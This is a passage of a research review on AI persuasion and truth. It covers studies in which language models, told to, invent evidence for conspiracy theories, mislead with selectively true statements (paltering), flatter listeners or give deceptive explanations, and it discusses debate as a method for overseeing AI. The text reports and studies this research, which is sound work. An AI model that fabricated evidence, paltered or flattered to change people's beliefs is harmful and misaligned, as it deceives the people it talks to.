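Even a little checking would make it risky to invent many claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, so a listener who looked up three random claims from one of them would find at least one inaccuracy about two times in three. But if a persuader made up only one decisive claim out of 22, the same check would miss it about six times in seven.

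## Language models arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If inventing evidence helps falsehood more than truth, a ban on inventing it should give truth an advantage. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 American adults. Language models argued for or against conspiracy theories; some were allowed to make up evidence, and others were told to be accurate. The paper is an expanded version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

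Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why it seemed partly believable and partly doubtful. Many chose familiar theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination or the Moon landings. A model summarized the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each of them a model that argued either for the theory or against it.

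Participants typically sent four or five messages in each conversation, about 120 words in all, and then rated the sentence again. Three of the experiments used GPT-4o, which wrote between 800 and 1,300 words per conversation on average. Half of these conversations ended within about five and a half minutes.

### With permission to invent evidence

In two of the GPT-4o experiments, the model had instructions to make the most compelling case it could, speak as a confident expert and invent evidence if that helped, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. One experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the other used the standard version. The safeguards mattered little, because the standard model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to.

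The table gives the average change in belief, in points on the 100-point scale, and the share of the model's supporting claims that a second AI system with web access rated as false.

| Model | Participants | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to invent | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
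| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the models were free to invent evidence, they moved people about equally far whether they argued for or against a conspiracy theory. The average difference in the first two rows, weighted by precision, favors falsehood by about a third of a point, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. An average advantage for truth of more than a point or two is therefore unlikely.

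The averages do not show how much the size of the change varied between participants. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory made many people slightly more confident in it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. The upper limit of the scale may explain part of this difference, since the average participant started at 55 and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

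A very large change of mind was therefore somewhat better evidence than a small one that the model was arguing for the truth. If we treat all the theories as false, a shift of 40 points or more multiplies the odds that it was by 16/7, or about 2.3. Someone who had no idea which side the model was on should then be 70% confident that it was arguing for the truth.

The participants' opinions of the arguments would have misled them. They rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale). They also said they learned more new information when the model argued for the theory (6.2 versus 5.1 on a ten-point scale), and found it more collaborative. They thought it was equally unbiased whichever side it argued. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the model had argued for the theory.

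Costello and colleagues suggest that the model seemed more collaborative when arguing for a theory because participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so it was agreeing with them. That agreement could also have helped it persuade them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments on reasoning questions, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

### Requiring accurate arguments

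In the experiment in the table's last row, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. They told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so GPT-4o could evidently identify many of the false claims it would otherwise have made.

Under the rule, arguments for the conspiracy theories raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while arguments against them stayed about as effective. The arguments against the theories now changed belief by 6.4 points more than the arguments for them.

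Part of this advantage arose because the model did not really argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of them and found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to present accurate facts.

For the overall average to be 4.6 points, the conversations in which the model complied must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. The rule therefore made the model about four points less persuasive even when it argued for the theory, and the model's failures to comply lowered the average by about three more. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, but by this arithmetic the weaker arguments contributed slightly more.

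The compliant conversations may not be a fair sample, though, because the model may have refused to defend the theories that were hardest to defend. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues checked whether the model would also have argued for each theory it had argued against. They then compared the conversations in which it argued for a theory only with those in which it argued against a theory it would also have defended. Arguing against the theory still moved people 3.1 points further, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1 (p = .045). This is weak evidence that an advantage remains when the model complies, especially since the researchers had not preregistered any of this experiment's analyses.

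The larger advantage for truth, which includes the non-compliant conversations, is much more secure, and it came from the rule on the persuader rather than from the listeners. If listeners had been catching false claims, the advantage should have been largest where false claims were most common. But when the standard model was free to invent evidence, it made false claims five times as often when arguing for the theories as when arguing against them, and it was about equally persuasive in both cases. Arguments against the theories were more persuasive than arguments for them only once the rule had removed most of the false claims.

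### Misleading people with true statements

The model could still raise belief in a false theory when nearly everything it said was true. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, a term they take from a 2017 paper by Rogers and colleagues. A persuader who palters can select suggestive facts and omit their context, or put two facts side by side so that the listener infers a connection.

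A persuader can mislead people about the Kennedy assassination, for example, without saying anything false. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy was probably killed as a result of a conspiracy, which sounds decisive. But the committee relied heavily on a sound recording that seemed to show a second gunman, and in 1982 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences rejected that evidence. The persuader can cite the committee's conclusion and leave out the panel's.

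A simple calculation shows how much a persuader can mislead a listener by selecting facts. Suppose that ten equally strong facts bear on a theory. Three of them each double the odds that it is true, and the other seven each halve those odds. A listener who starts at even odds and hears all ten should end up at odds of 1 to 16, or 6%. If the persuader mentions only the three favourable facts and the listener takes them for a fair sample, the odds become 8 to 1, or 89%. A listener who already knew that there were three favourable facts, and that the persuader would mention only those, should stay at even odds.

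The same example suggests why the accuracy rule gives truth only a limited advantage. There are seven facts to use against the theory and three to use for it. If the conversation has time for only three facts, neither side runs out, and the rule makes no difference. The conversations in these experiments contained about 12 specific, checkable claims on average, and a theory that many people find half-believable may well have a dozen facts in its favour. Truth's larger supply of facts should matter more when the conversation is long or the listener keeps asking for more evidence.

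Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations in each experiment with the highest average accuracy. In these conversations, arguments for the theories raised belief by 10.7 points when the model had no safeguards, by 11.5 points when the standard model was free to invent evidence, and by 5.1 points under the accuracy rule. With the standard model, the most accurate conversations were almost as persuasive as the average one.

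This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rule worked simply by removing false claims. If false claims were a large part of what persuaded people, conversations with few of them should have been clearly less persuasive even without the rule. Perhaps the most accurate conversations were about theories with more truth in them, which would be easier to defend honestly. Or the rule may also have changed the model's manner, for instance by making it add more caveats. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so it isn't clear that a persuader that followed the rule exactly but still spoke with complete confidence would lose as much of its persuasive power.

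### Correcting the false claims afterwards

Everyone who had talked to a model arguing for a theory then received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions. Its task was to identify and rebut each false claim.

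One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The standard model supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. Costello and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and most people moved much less. On average, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the experiment without safeguards, leaving participants 5.8 points below where they had started. With the standard model, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving them 3.2 points below their starting level.

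The deception appears to have done some harm even after it was corrected. When the model had no safeguards, people who heard it argue against the theory from the start finished 12.1 points below their starting belief, about twice the drop among people who were first misled and then corrected. The correction also came immediately and included an admission that the persuader might have lied. People misled in ordinary life get no such admission, and whoever tries to correct them later will rarely have a transcript of what they were told.

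In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against a theory also received a correction. The correction reversed the effect of arguments for the theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them. This gave truth an advantage that had not appeared in the original conversations. A true conclusion can still be well supported after false claims made in its favor are corrected, because there is other evidence for it. In this experiment, however, the advantage depended on a second speaker who knew which claims were false.

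### Newer models and public statements

The fourth experiment had 1,272 participants and used four newer models with their usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | Conversations in which it did argue for the theory | False claims when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
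| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not stated | 21% | 3.6% |

Claude, Grok and Gemini moved people further than GPT-4o had, but on average they were about as persuasive arguing for the conspiracy theories as against them. Belief rose by 20.1 points when they argued for the theories and fell by 20.3 when they argued against them. Claude made false claims about half as often as the other two and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to prove much, but this fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that false claims add no more to persuasion than other claims do.

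When told to argue for the theories, GPT-5.2 argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%, so the people it was supposed to convince became less convinced. This gave truth a very large advantage, but again by limiting what the persuader would do, and people who talked to the other three models had no such protection.

Costello and colleagues did find one asymmetry that seems to come from the listeners. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to publish it. Arguments against the theories reduced the proportion who would publish a post in favour by 23.9 percentage points, and increased the proportion who would publish one against by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theories had little effect. The proportion who would publish a post in favour rose by 8.8 points after conversations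 with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and any of these increases could be due to chance.

So people were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they came to believe. Costello and colleagues point to earlier evidence that sharing falsehoods harms a person's reputation. But conspiracy theories are disreputable as well as mostly false, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made people reluctant to share them. If they were avoiding embarrassment, they would also be reluctant to share an unpopular truth that contradicted a respectable falsehood.

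### Honest and deceptive explanations

Someone who reads a short explanation cannot question the persuader. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5. An AI system then labeled each headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some people saw only this verdict, and others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. About half of the explanations were deceptive, meaning they supported the wrong verdict.

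Wrong verdicts were more convincing when they came with an explanation, which lowered belief in true headlines by a further 0.72 points and raised belief in false ones by a further 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

Only the comparison with honest explanations bears on the truth advantage, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. Danry and colleagues did not plan it in advance, and they measured how far each rating moved without correcting for where it started. If readers already leaned toward the right answer, honest explanations had less room to move their ratings.

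Readers paid some attention to the reasoning. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by about a third of a point less when their claims, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. The difference was similar for true headlines, but there it could have been due to chance. So readers could notice when a conclusion did not follow, but that does not protect them from an explanation whose only flaw is an invented premise.

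The experiment also had a trivia half with 610 participants, which Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). One printed example is the statement that the black box in a plane is black, which the researchers marked as true. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the explanation labelled deceptive correctly stated, so a participant who believed that explanation would have counted as deceived. Other trivia items may have been sound, but somebody should check the labels before relying on that half.

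Two smaller studies also give little sign that explanations help readers tell true from false. In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one argument for and one against each of 120 rumours and news claims. Readers who saw both judged the claims correctly about 55% of the time, less often than people who saw no arguments. But the researchers recruited only two readers from each of six demographic groups, so a few careless people could have produced this result.

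*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a model's answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards. With 25 people in each condition, the study can detect only large differences. Acceptance would also rise if the reasoning and explanations made all answers more convincing, whether right or wrong.

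### How far the conspiracy results extend

Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for false claims, which is reasonable on average because their fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, with the rest in between. A few topics, such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, are still in dispute, but too few of the theories were true to hide a large persuasive advantage for truth.

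A more serious problem is that the false side always had the more surprising story. It claimed that powerful people had done something in secret, and the true side claimed that they hadn't. People may find secret plots more interesting than their absence, as the higher ratings for new information suggest. Truth could then have had an advantage that novelty cancelled out. To test this, an experimenter would need to include conspiracies that really happened, so that the surprising story was sometimes true.

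The accuracy rule can exclude only what the model recognises as false. GPT-4o could follow it because people have written a great deal about well-known conspiracy theories, including detailed rebuttals. A model that had learned a common error could repeat it even while applying the rule, and a fact-checking system that relied on the same sources might miss it. The rule is therefore most dependable on questions that somebody has already answered, which are the questions where people least need a reflection procedure.

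The results also come from people who were undecided. Arguments against conspiracy theories can move firmer believers. American University reports that an earlier chatbot, DebunkBot, reduced belief by 20% among more than 2,000 believers, and that one in four became actively sceptical. According to the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, the effect came mainly from the facts the model supplied and persisted when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello and colleagues leave to future research whether arguments for conspiracy theories can move firm sceptics. The result could well be different, because Jones and colleagues found an advantage for truth only among people who had been very confident of their answer beforehand.

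## How the listener's knowledge affects the advantage for truth

The conspiracy experiments included only undecided people. In four experiments on reasoning questions, Jones and colleagues also tested people who were nearly certain of their answers.

Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forwards (it moves forwards). The participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and told the language models they could lie. Participants knew only that the adviser might be wrong.

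The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record of defending the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so it defended the truth if the participant had been wrong and a falsehood if the participant had been right. The adviser succeeded if the participant finally chose its answer. The table gives the results of the fifth conversation.

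| Experiment and adviser | Judges | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Average confidence beforehand | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | 123 students | Yes | 21% | 76% | 82% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | 128 students | No | 23% | not stated | not stated |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | 203 students | About half of them | 95% | not tested | 42% |
| 4: another participant | 123 adults | Yes | about 90% | 65% | 33% |
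| 4: GPT-5 | 140 adults | Yes | about 90% | 78% | 63% |

Before analysing any data, Jones and colleagues preregistered predictions that truth would have an advantage in Experiments 1 and 4. The prediction failed in Experiment 1, where the small difference in favour of falsehood could easily be chance (p = .46). An exploratory check of Experiment 2 found no difference. In Experiment 4 the prediction held for all advisers taken together (p = .002) and for human advisers alone (p = .001), but GPT-5's 15-point advantage for truth narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .060). The human advantage was about twice as large as GPT-5's, but that difference was not significant (p = .27), so it is still unclear whether truth helps human persuaders more than it helps models.

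A change of mind multiplies the odds that the adviser is right by the adviser's success rate when right divided by its success rate when wrong. For human advisers this ratio is 65/33, or about 2.0, so a judge who first thought the adviser equally likely to be right or wrong should be about 66% confident in the new answer. GPT-5 changed more minds, but its ratio is 78/63, or about 1.2, so the same judge should be only 55% confident.

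### Confidence in a right answer

Experiments 1 and 4 differed in more than confidence, since Experiment 4 also used a newer model, fewer questions, and adults recruited online instead of students. To look at confidence more directly, Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations from all four experiments with the fifth conversations from Experiments 1, 2 and 4. They excluded the other conversations because the adviser's track record in those was confounded with whether it was defending the truth. This analysis was exploratory, but it covered 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant.

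The models succeeded with 81% of true answers and 71% of false ones. Truth's advantage grew with the participant's initial confidence (p = .003). In the fitted statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of that growth came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of talking them out of their answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

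One likely reason is that some people who are sure of a right answer know why it is right. They may remember how a balloon behaves in a car, or be able to work it out. People who are sure of a wrong answer can have strong intuitions and plausible reasons, but not that kind of knowledge. If this is right, some of the advantage comes from what listeners already knew rather than from the quality of the adviser's case. That part of the advantage would do little for someone who starts out ignorant, however carefully they listen.

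Listeners also cannot rely on confidence alone. In the initial survey, participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong, though the researchers had chosen questions that many people get wrong. Suppose a participant who is right 55% of the time at this level of confidence meets a model that disagrees. Using the estimates for 90% confidence, the model will persuade the participant of a falsehood 33% of the time (0.55 × 0.60) and of the truth 35% of the time (0.45 × 0.77). A participant who gives in has about a 51% chance of being right, compared with about 68% for one who holds out.

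General expertise did not seem to make students harder to persuade, although those who said they had studied physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers in those subjects. Students who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. The adviser's success rate was about 4 points lower for each standard deviation increase on the questionnaire's scale for this trait. But being harder to persuade could protect wrong answers as well as right ones.

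The advantage also varied by question. It held for most but reversed for a few, including whether the repeating decimal 0.999... equals 1. Advisers found the true answer, that it does, harder to defend than the false one, probably because the two expressions look different.

### What conversation adds

In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues gave about half of the students only the adviser's answer, with no reasons and no conversation. The figures below cover only cases from the first four questions in which the adviser disagreed with a student who never learned the right answers.

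| What the student received | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 25% | 32% |
| A conversation | 81% | 48% |

The bare answers gave truth no advantage. Conversation raised the success rate by 56 points for true answers and by 16 points for false ones.

The students' prior knowledge can't explain the advantage for truth unless the conversation gave them a chance to use it. A student who half remembers some physics can do little with the bare statement that a balloon moves backwards, but can object to a bad explanation of why it does. Suppose instead that 41% of the students with right answers knew them for certain and never gave way, while everybody else gave way equally often to truths and falsehoods. That would explain the results for conversation, since 59% of 81% is 48%. But the advantage should then have appeared with bare answers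 too, despite their low success rate. They succeeded with 25% of truths, so they should have succeeded with only about 15% of falsehoods, but they succeeded with 32%.

This is the best evidence in the four experiments that discussion itself favours the truth, but it is exploratory, and the students in Experiment 3 may have become suspicious of an adviser that kept making bad arguments. In these four conversations, an adviser that defended a true answer had been right every time before, and one that defended a false answer had been wrong every time. The advantage was small and uncertain in the first conversation (65% against 59% for students who got no feedback) and grew over the next three. In Experiment 2 it was already large in the first conversation (88% against 54%) and did not grow. By the fifth question in Experiment 3, however, any suspicion of the adviser had no visible effect.

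### Persuaders who gave up

Models abandoned the answer they were assigned to defend in 8.0% of the conversations where that answer was false, but in only one of the 1,467 where it was true. When defending a falsehood, they conceded more often if the participant disagreed with them (11.0%) than if the participant agreed (2.6%), and concessions became more common as the session went on. The participant's resistance was not always the cause, since about a fifth of the concessions came in the model's first message, and in 14 of 119 cases the model corrected a participant who already shared its assigned wrong answer.

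When a model disagreed with the participant, it succeeded 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it conceded. Concessions could therefore create an advantage for truth even if listeners were no better at resisting falsehoods than truths. Only 12 of the 677 pooled conversations contained a concession, but removing them narrowed the gap from 81% against 71% to 81% against 73%, and raised the p-value from .011 to .053. Removing them also strengthened the link between confidence and the advantage for truth.

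The estimate that includes concessions shows what happens with advisers that sometimes give up. Leaving concessions out gives a better idea of how a more stubborn adviser would do, but probably makes truth's advantage look too small, because models often conceded to people who argued back well and might have failed to persuade those people anyway. Jones and colleagues therefore treat this estimate as a lower bound.

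GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so concessions can't explain its 15-point advantage for truth. Human advisers conceded in 39 of 614 conversations, often in their first message, and some others never really argued for their assigned answer. The human advantage for truth did not depend on these cases. Without them, humans succeeded in 64% of first and fifth conversations when arguing for truths and 37% when arguing for falsehoods, compared with 59% and 34% with them included.

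### Arguing against one's own answer

The human advisers had taken the same survey, so the researchers knew what each had originally thought. Advisers who had to argue against their own answer did about as well in the fifth conversation as those who argued for it (48% compared with 50%). But these averages combine results for truths and falsehoods, which differed greatly.

| Adviser's position in the fifth conversation | Success with true answers | Success with false answers |
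|---|---|---|
| Arguing for their own original answer | 56% | 43% |
| Arguing against their own original answer | 74% | 26% |

The adviser always argued against the judge's answer, even when the two had started with the same answer, as in the second row. When both had been right, the adviser had to defend the falsehood and rarely succeeded. Jones and colleagues suggest that people find it hard, mentally or socially, to make a good case for something they believe is false.

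That can't be the whole explanation, because the most successful advisers were also arguing against what they had believed. They had originally got the question wrong and now had to defend the right answer. But they could find a sound argument for it, and finding one may have convinced them before they tried to convince anyone else. The low figure for falsehoods may also be partly due to the questions, because two people are most likely to agree on the right answer when it is easy to see why it is right.

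This analysis was also exploratory. It divided 123 conversations into four groups, and the difference between the rows was borderline significant (p = .051). In another comparison, advisers defending the truth did about equally well whether they had originally been wrong (57%) or right (55%), which suggests that people can defend a true answer about as well without believing it.

There is no such evidence for models. The true answer was nearly always the one the model would have given if asked directly, and a model may argue better for whatever its training inclines it to say. If so, truth's advantage would disappear or reverse on questions where the model had learned an error in training.

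Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended true answers, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One human adviser told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When defending false answers, both kinds of adviser nearly always said something false. They relied on misleading statements alone in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. The advisers had permission to lie, so the experiments show little about how listeners would cope with a persuader who could mislead them only with true statements.

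Advisers who flattered succeeded more often, but they may have been flattering participants who were already changing their minds. Jones and colleagues therefore looked only at opening messages and controlled for what the participant had just said. Flattery in the opening message was still associated with 2.5 times the odds of success. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and other evidence suggests that it matters less than this result implies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot's flattery predicted changes in users' choices less well than its agreement with them or its share of supporting arguments. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 was also highly persuasive, though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

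### Falsehoods noticed, advisers still trusted

Over a series of conversations, truth could have a second advantage. If listeners reject some of an adviser's false claims, they should begin to doubt the adviser, and the next falsehood should be less likely to persuade them. In these experiments, that happened only when somebody told participants the right answers.

In Experiment 1, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, they accepted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right before, and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, participants weren't told the right answers, and the rates were 90% and 89%. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. With feedback, advisers with perfect records won 67% of the time and those with the worst possible records won 21%. Without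 feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had preregistered these comparisons and had expected people to distrust the bad adviser at least a little even without feedback.

This is surprising because the same students had rejected many of the bad adviser's earlier falsehoods. In Experiment 2, they relied on the bad adviser as much as the good one, though they said afterwards that the bad one had been wrong more often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

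The design gave participants little basis for judging the advisers, though. A natural way to judge an adviser is by how often it agrees with things you are sure of. Here every adviser agreed with two of the participant's confident answers and disagreed with two, and the participant had been wrong about half of those answers. Earlier studies, which offered that clue or similar ones, found that people could judge advisers without feedback. Listeners might therefore do better on subjects where their confident beliefs are mostly right. The man deciding about his will cannot know whether morality is such a subject for him, and nobody will tell him the right answer after each conversation.

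Even feedback mostly destroyed trust rather than building it, because an adviser that starts with a lot of trust has little to gain from being right. GPT-5 won 83% of its first conversations with people who disagreed with it, before it had any record, while human advisers won 50%.

### More persuasive models

As models become more persuasive, a listener's change of mind may become even weaker evidence of truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a shift in this direction in consultancy, where one model, the consultant, tries to convince a judge of an answer. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge, another model, could not read. To make a consultant more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument and had a separate model choose the most convincing. This helped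 consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

The quiz with paid persuaders fits this too. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), the revised account of that experiment, reports that Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger with false answers than with true ones. The ratio of the success rate with true answers to the rate with false answers was 2.4 for humans and 1.9 for Claude. Part of the reason is that humans already succeeded with most true answers, which left Claude less room to do better.

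Models have become considerably more persuasive since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, canvassers tried to raise money for a charity their firm had worked for, and the model raised about 15 pence more per person than they did, out of a possible £1.

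The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it.

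Like the earlier experiments on political positions, these can't measure the truth advantage, because nobody had a true or false conclusion to defend. A model that is better at changing minds about policy could in principle be better mainly at defending truths. But listeners showed little ability to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation (r = 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion. If models are more persuasive because they supply more claims than anyone can check, that should help them defend falsehoods as well as truths.

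Suppose a future model had twice GPT-5's odds of success with both true and false answers. It would convince confident listeners of 88% of truths and 77% of falsehoods, and the ratio of the two rates would fall from 1.24 to 1.13. This assumes that the listeners know no more than the ones in Experiment 4 and have no better way to check what they hear.

The advantage for truth might change over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the models' effect on their policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Jones and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after each conversation. Nobody yet knows whether belief in false answers fades faster than belief in true ones, as it might if people later come across contrary evidence.

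## Debates between two opposed advocates

A listener who can't check an adviser's claims may be able to bring in a second adviser who can. The man with the will could invite somebody who thinks he should leave everything to his children, let the two advisers argue, and then decide. Truth has an advantage in argument when listeners reject flawed arguments more often than sound ones, and an opponent who points out flaws should widen that difference. But the opponent will also attack sound arguments, and if those attacks are equally effective, adding him doesn't help.

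### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two copies of a system each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy said the most useful true things, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system trained to win should learn to tell the truth.

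"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passport services and has not seen a full comparison of the two places, but he can still decide because each debater had a reason to mention whatever would hurt the other's case most.

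The mathematical version shows more clearly why a liar should lose. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and Bob says her total is wrong. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too. Bob picks the half with the wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. If Alice's total was right, she can answer honestly throughout and Bob will never find a wrong count.

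Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in the class that computer scientists call PSPACE. This class covers everything a computer could work out with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. The proof assumes that an honest debater can always find the wrong part of an opponent's argument, and on some questions nobody can.

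It also assumes that the judge lets one exposed flaw decide the debate. Irving and colleagues think people may find this unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. Arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence are another difficulty, because refuting one piece doesn't refute the whole.

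Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate without language. Two search programs had access to the full image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, received only six of its pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each chose three of the pixels, it was right 74.4% of the time. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. This commitment prevented the liar from changing its answer and left the judge with two digits to choose between instead of ten.

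The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether lying would still be harder than telling the truth where facts are harder to check, and whether people could judge debaters much better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### A debate about a story the judge has not read

Most early experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that matched the text so the judge knew which were real.

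In one debate from the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. Both answers described her as Eddie's friend and neighbour. The true answer added that they go prospecting together, find no radioactivity, and have lunch. The false one added that he teaches her all about isotopes on a hike.

The debater with the true answer began by quoting Eddie, who first insists that there must be uranium nearby and later gives up for the day. The other debater quoted a long passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. Both sets of quotations were real. In the next round, the first debater said that Eddie gave this explanation over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The second debater quoted more of the explanation, and by the last round was arguing that Teena's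 education ran through the whole story, so the timing didn't matter. The judge chose the true answer with 85% confidence.

The debater on the false side was paltering, using real quotations but leaving out where the conversation took place. A consultant with no opponent to answer could have done the same, and the judge would have had to guess that the scene might not belong to the hike. In the debate, the opponent had also read the story and could supply the missing context in one line.

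An opponent can also fail to do this. In another of these debates, the question was what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul is looking for a source of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater with the true answer kept quoting the line about meat but never quoted the words just before it, which show that the narrator had asked Paul the question. The other debater attributed the line about tourists to Paul, and the judge chose the false answer with 55% confidence.

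### The first experiments

The first attempts with human judges failed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

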